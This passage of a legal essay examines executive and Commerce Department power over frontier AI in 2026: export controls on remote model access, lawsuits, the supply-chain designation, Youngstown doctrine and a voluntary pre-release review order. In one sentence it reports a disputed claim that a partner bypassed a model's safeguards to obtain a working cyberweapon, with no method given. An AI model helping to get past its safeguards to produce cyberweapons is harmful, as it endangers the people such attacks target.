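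For years Commerce had treated this kind of access as outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In 2016 the department added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. *Loper Bright* gives little help to an agency that suddenly changes a reading it has held since 2009. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power.

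Commerce has two replies. The first is that access might give away a model's abilities even if nobody copies the weights, through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with considerable work, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison weakens Commerce's argument, but a court worried about distillation might doubt it, since copying a model's abilities may not require reconstructing the model.

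The second reply is that the answers themselves are technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a tool for cyberattacks could qualify. Rozenshtein (2026) considered this argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* when he called the legal framework "facially plausible." On his account, control of the weights fits the law best but would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees, while control of dangerous answers is arguable. A ban on all foreign access also depends on the claim that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers and that only a complete ban would work.

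The two sides disagreed about the facts behind that last step. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

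Rozenshtein wrote his defense on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, which made the defense harder to maintain. Commerce imposed the license requirement on the two models, not on any kind of answer, and did not name the controlled items that the answers might help someone develop. Commerce plausibly has authority over the weights, but its authority over ordinary users looks weak.

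The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers some dealings that export control law does not, and the Treasury Department already uses it to restrict certain cloud services for Russia. But IEEPA also forbids controls on "informational materials," which may well include a model's answers.

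On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and after about two and a half weeks of negotiation it had partly reversed the directive. The letter may still have had a lasting effect. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate with the voluntary framework in the June executive order, Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." Baker had similarly observed of the DPA that the government can sometimes get what it wants merely because it might have the authority.

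### The Legion suit and the limits on review

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued over the export directive, though Anthropic did not. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23, Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quoted Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority and that models are informational materials.

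No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The government could argue that the dispute became moot once Commerce eased the restriction. Legion would answer that Commerce could send another letter at any time.

If a court does reach the merits, Legion's main difficulty will be ECRA's exemption from the APA. Congress exempted Commerce's functions under ECRA from the APA's public comment rules and judicial review provisions, including section 706, which *Loper Bright* interpreted. Formally, then, a company challenging an export control has no right under the APA to have a judge decide the statute's best reading.

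Such a company can still claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers (*ultra vires*). This is much harder to prove than a misreading, and in 2025 the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass." In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over allegations of forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the court hearing Legion's case, required the company to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and specific prohibition, and the company lost.

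The exemption therefore undoes much of *Loper Bright*'s effect. An unclear statute still helps the agency under ECRA, because a court that finds the meaning of "release" debatable will have trouble finding a clear violation. Legion might do better arguing that Commerce ignored the interagency process, since that condition is more specific.

Legion could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which does not depend on the APA. Some justices would resist applying it to an export control, which looks like foreign affairs, but Legion would point to the directive's effect on people inside the United States. The exemption probably doesn't bar constitutional claims either, though under *Dalton* a company can't turn every statutory argument into a constitutional one. A company could also ignore an "is informed" letter and dispute its legality if prosecuted, but a willful violation of ECRA carries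 up to twenty years in prison.

The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but, unlike export control law, not from judicial review. If the Pentagon or the Commerce Department had carried out Hegseth's threat, Anthropic could have asked a court to decide the best reading of Title I. The government's export directive was safer from review, even though it rested on a weaker reading of its statute than a DPA demand for Claude on new terms would have.

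### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic won a case over its designation as a supply-chain risk, a label the Pentagon used instead of the DPA. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had applied the label to punish the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that Lin found no support for such penalties in the Constitution or the statute the government had invoked, and that the government would probably fight the ruling. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), that designation had a different legal basis, and the majority accepted that continued use of Claude posed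 a security risk covered by the law. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The reported grounds for both rulings concern what particular statutes allowed and, in Lin's case, whether the government had retaliated against a critic, so they do not depend on Jackson's categories.

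## What does the silence of Congress tell a court?

If a court decides that none of the statutes the government cites authorizes its AI order, the government can still argue that no statute forbids the order and that the president may therefore act on independent power. On that argument, the order would fall in Jackson's category two, which he covered in a single paragraph.

Jackson's remark that congressional inertia may "sometimes, at least as a practical matter," invite a president to act is more an observation about politics than a rule a judge could apply. Coenen and Sullivan (2021), in *The Elusive Zone of Twilight*, quote two other scholars who called Jackson's guidance "simultaneously inspiring and useless." Coenen and Sullivan surveyed the federal decisions that cited *Youngstown* and found about a hundred that applied Jackson's framework, of which at most fifteen dealt with category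 two. Judges often avoid that category by straining to find permission or prohibition in a statute, or by dismissing the case.

Congressional silence helps a president only if he already has some constitutional claim over the subject, because in Youngstown's second category he must rely on his independent powers alone.

### How the Supreme Court has read silence

The case that helped presidents most is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In November 1979, Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. To free them, the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering firm with a claim against Iran argued that the president could not suspend its lawsuit.

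Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found that neither IEEPA nor an older statute on hostages authorized the suspension, but he upheld it anyway. He wrote that presidential acts lie along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition, rather than falling neatly into three pigeonholes. He placed this one near the authorization end because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments without asking the Senate, and Congress had created a procedure for implementing such settlements and amended it as new ones were made. Rehnquist inferred that Congress accepted the practice. An appeals court had noted in a parallel case that Congress once ordered a president to renegotiate a settlement with Czechoslovakia, so it knew how to object.

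The same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. Law professor Harold Koh argued that if Congress had explicitly approved such agreements before, its failure to approve this one might signal disapproval.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against the president. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated a treaty in the cases of Mexican nationals on death row, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused. Chief Justice Roberts held that the treaties had no force in American courts without legislation, and that the Senate had ratified them on that understanding. This put Bush's instruction in category three. Bush's lawyers also relied on the practice of settling claims, but Roberts answered that they could not name one earlier instance of a president giving state courts such an order.

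Dodge (2008), in *Medellin and Youngstown*, acknowledged oversimplifying but summarized the pattern well: Jackson treated congressional silence as disapproval, Rehnquist treated it as approval, and Roberts went back to treating it as disapproval. Roberts was Rehnquist's law clerk when the Court decided *Dames & Moore*, and a memo in his White House files, now at the Reagan Library, defended the decision's use of acquiescence. But in the February 2026 tariff case, he called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow," and a footnote in the Supreme Court opinion collects five passages in which Rehnquist had said much the same. A government lawyer who relies on *Dames & Moore* to defend an AI order will probably have those passages quoted in response.

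### Why AI has no acquiescence yet

The test for acquiescence comes from Justice Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown*. He asked for a "systematic, unbroken" executive practice that Congress had long known about and never questioned.

Presidential control of frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Frontier models are only a few years old, and Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. The export directive of June 2026 was unprecedented in breadth. Commerce partly reversed it within weeks, and a congressman questioned the official responsible in July.

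The government's best answer would be *Barquero v. United States* (1994), in which the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld an agreement with Mexico to share tax records. The court accepted a history of acquiescence even though it admitted that the history was short. But it had already found that a statute authorized the agreement, and the case concerned a deal with a foreign country, not the regulation of an American industry. *Youngstown* is a better guide to domestic cases. Congress did nothing for almost eight weeks after Truman reported the seizure, and the majority did not count that inaction in his favor.

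Bradley and Morrison (2012) distinguish acquiescence as agreement, where Congress shares the president's view of the law, from acquiescence as waiver, where it gives up an objection by not making it. They also describe structural obstacles to congressional action. To stop a president, Congress normally needs a bill that passes both houses and survives a veto, and members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him, so a Congress that strongly disapproved could easily do nothing. On a subject as new as frontier AI, Congress may also be silent because it has not made up its mind.

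### Does silence help the president or hurt him?

Suppose a president requires licenses for large training runs, and Congress has passed no law about them. Both sides in a lawsuit could cite that silence. The government would rely on category two and stress that Congress has not objected, while the challenger would invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress.

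Defenders of Jackson's framework can answer that the two rules concern different kinds of power. It makes sense to demand proof of delegation under the major questions doctrine, which applies to power delegated by Congress, whereas category two applies to the president's independent power, so a court need only ask whether Congress has interfered. A president can therefore lose under the major questions doctrine and still win under category two. Gorsuch made the same distinction in the tariff case when he exempted presidents who use only their own constitutional powers.

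This mostly works, but *Dames & Moore* doesn't fit the distinction. Rehnquist used statutes that did not grant the power as evidence that Congress accepted it. Law professor Kevin Stack, quoted by Coenen and Sullivan, wrote that the Court "aggregated delegations of statutory authority to find a power" that no single statute conferred. A government lawyer could similarly argue that because the DPA lets the president direct industry, ECRA lets him control technology, and IEEPA lets him act in emergencies, Congress must accept a broad presidential role in AI. The major questions doctrine exists to stop that kind of argument. If a court won't find a vast power in one vague statute, it's hard to see why it should infer that power from three taken together.

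The two rules also conflict less than they seem to, because novelty weakens a president's case under both. In *Medellín* the lack of any earlier example defeated the claim of acquiescence, and in the tariff case it was evidence that IEEPA did not include the power. Since nearly everything a president does about frontier AI is new, the two rules will often lead to the same result. They are most likely to conflict over measures that rely on a real constitutional power but also change how private companies behave at home.

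### Which AI measures fall in the zone of twilight?

Coenen and Sullivan propose that judges in a category two case ask how receptive Congress appears to be and how closely the action fits the president's own constitutional functions. For AI, Congress's attitude is mostly unknown, so judges would have to rely mainly on the second question.

A president's power is strongest when he directs the armed forces. As commander in chief, he can order commanders to use AI to analyze satellite images, or forbid them to let it choose targets, even if Congress has said nothing. Congress could still restrict the military's use of AI by statute or refuse to fund it.

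Diplomacy is nearly as safe. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court relied on two centuries of congressional acquiescence in executive agreements, which presidents make with other countries without Senate approval. A president could probably agree with Britain to share test results on frontier models. Using the agreement to control people at home is riskier. In *Garamendi*, the Court let agreements with European governments override a California law on Holocaust-era insurance, but those agreements settled old claims, and presidents had long used executive agreements for that purpose. An agreement written to override state AI laws would look more like Bush's instruction to Texas.

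Federal procurement is a closer case because the government may choose what it buys but can also use its purchases to regulate. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld an order that made bidders on federally funded construction adopt affirmative action in hiring. It reasoned that the order was valid under category two because no statute prohibited it, which treats silence almost as permission. The appeals court in Washington criticized that reasoning in 1979, and the one in Richmond refused in 1981 to enforce a related order that Congress had not authorized.

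A rule that agencies may buy only models that have passed a government security test should therefore survive, because it concerns the government's own purchases. A court might well strike down a rule requiring any company that sells to the government to get approval before releasing any model to anyone. Like Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, that rule would use the government's purchasing power to govern conduct well beyond the purchase.

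A president's legal case is weakest for rules that bind private developers who sell nothing to the government. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and the president has little independent power in this area that congressional silence could support. A federal court in Minnesota reasoned this way in 1994 about an 1850 presidential order ending the Chippewa's treaty rights to hunt and fish. Indian affairs belonged to Congress, so the lack of congressional authorization was enough to make the order invalid. A court would probably also strike down a presidential licensing rule for all large training runs, whether it put the rule in category two or three.

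### Has Congress really been silent?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but it has argued about one at length. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders then tried to put a similar measure in the annual defense bill and gave up in early December after opposition from both parties.

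On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursues much the same goal without Congress. The order (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a national standard from Congress and directs officials to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists." It creates a Justice Department task force to sue states, and directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband grants to states that have them.

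The AI executive order cannot cancel a state law, because that generally takes an act of Congress (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes a similar objection to the grants, because Congress must authorize the conditions on federal money and an executive order can't add new ones.

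The failed moratoriums may not show that Congress forbade this, because a rejected bill is usually poor evidence of anything. Senators who voted against the moratorium may have wanted to protect state power or child safety laws, or to have a chance to write a federal standard first. A vote in one house is also not a law, and if it could limit the president, the Senate could legislate without the House. Pending bills are easy to read both ways. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress described as early attempts at frontier AI governance, were before Congress in the second half of 2026. A challenger could argue that nobody would propose them if the president already had the power. The government could respond that their sponsors only want to give existing powers a clearer legal basis.

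Yet the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to a rejected proposal in *Youngstown*. Congress turned down a general seizure power in 1947 while writing the Taft-Hartley Act, which set out a different way to handle the same strikes. Black used the rejection to interpret a law that Congress had passed. Congress did not pass a comparable law alongside its AI votes. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill and put no federal AI policy in its place.

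The votes also concerned state laws, so they are almost no evidence of whether a president may license frontier models. They are more relevant to the dispute over broadband grants. According to Bullock, supporters of the moratorium had tried to use the same broadband program to make states comply. The Senate refused, and a little over five months later the president adopted the same method. This is the closest AI parallel to the events of 1947, but a challenger would still do better to start with the statute that created the grants.

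### Requests instead of orders

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, avoids most of these questions by asking companies to cooperate. The National Security Agency is to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," whom they choose together with officials. The order cites no statute for this and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

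Heath thinks the administration had no choice, because courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme that no statute plausibly authorized. On that view, the disclaimer is a concession to both Jackson and the major questions doctrine.

There is a good case for a voluntary system. A president doesn't need permission from Congress to ask a company for help, and the administration says it wants to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" to balance innovation and security. The approach had worked before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, had conducted more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five leading developers, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Officials can find dangerous flaws before a model is released to the public, and companies avoid a slow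 licensing process while they compete with China.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported a draft of the order for a further reason. They expected the government to seek access to frontier models anyway, and without a written process, it would do so through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case. They acknowledged that review delays releases, that a secret test lets officials favor some companies, and that a voluntary program can become compulsory. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May after his former adviser David Sacks reportedly raised the last concern.

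Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic the export directive. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "at the request of the US government." The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress saw the directive as an implicit threat behind every later request. Rasser concluded instead that the voluntary approach had failed by its own standards and that Congress should enact a narrow emergency power with deadlines and judicial review.

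The evidence that OpenAI gave in to a threat is circumstantial. Heath reports that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations, and argues that large developers gain from a system where they help choose who gets early access. OpenAI may have been quite willing, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two newest models overnight, and no company in that position can be sure how freely it is choosing.

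A court may have nothing to review. Jackson's categories classify presidential acts, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. It could sue over any threat behind the request. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that a New York official had unlawfully pressured insurers to drop the NRA. But that case concerned free speech, and an AI company would have to prove the threat while suing a government whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

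State legislators are in a similar position under Executive Order 14365. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) describes a Utah AI safety bill that won unanimous committee support, then failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. A judge can't reverse a bill's failure. The account doesn't prove that the order caused the failure, since legislatures often abandon bills and industry was also lobbying.

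Requests that nobody challenges could still affect the law later. If developers submit their models for review year after year and Congress does not object, a future president may cite the practice as acquiescence and make it compulsory. The framework's secrecy would weaken that claim, because Congress can hardly acquiesce in rules it has not seen. The Center for American Progress noted that several senators had written to the administration to ask about the framework.
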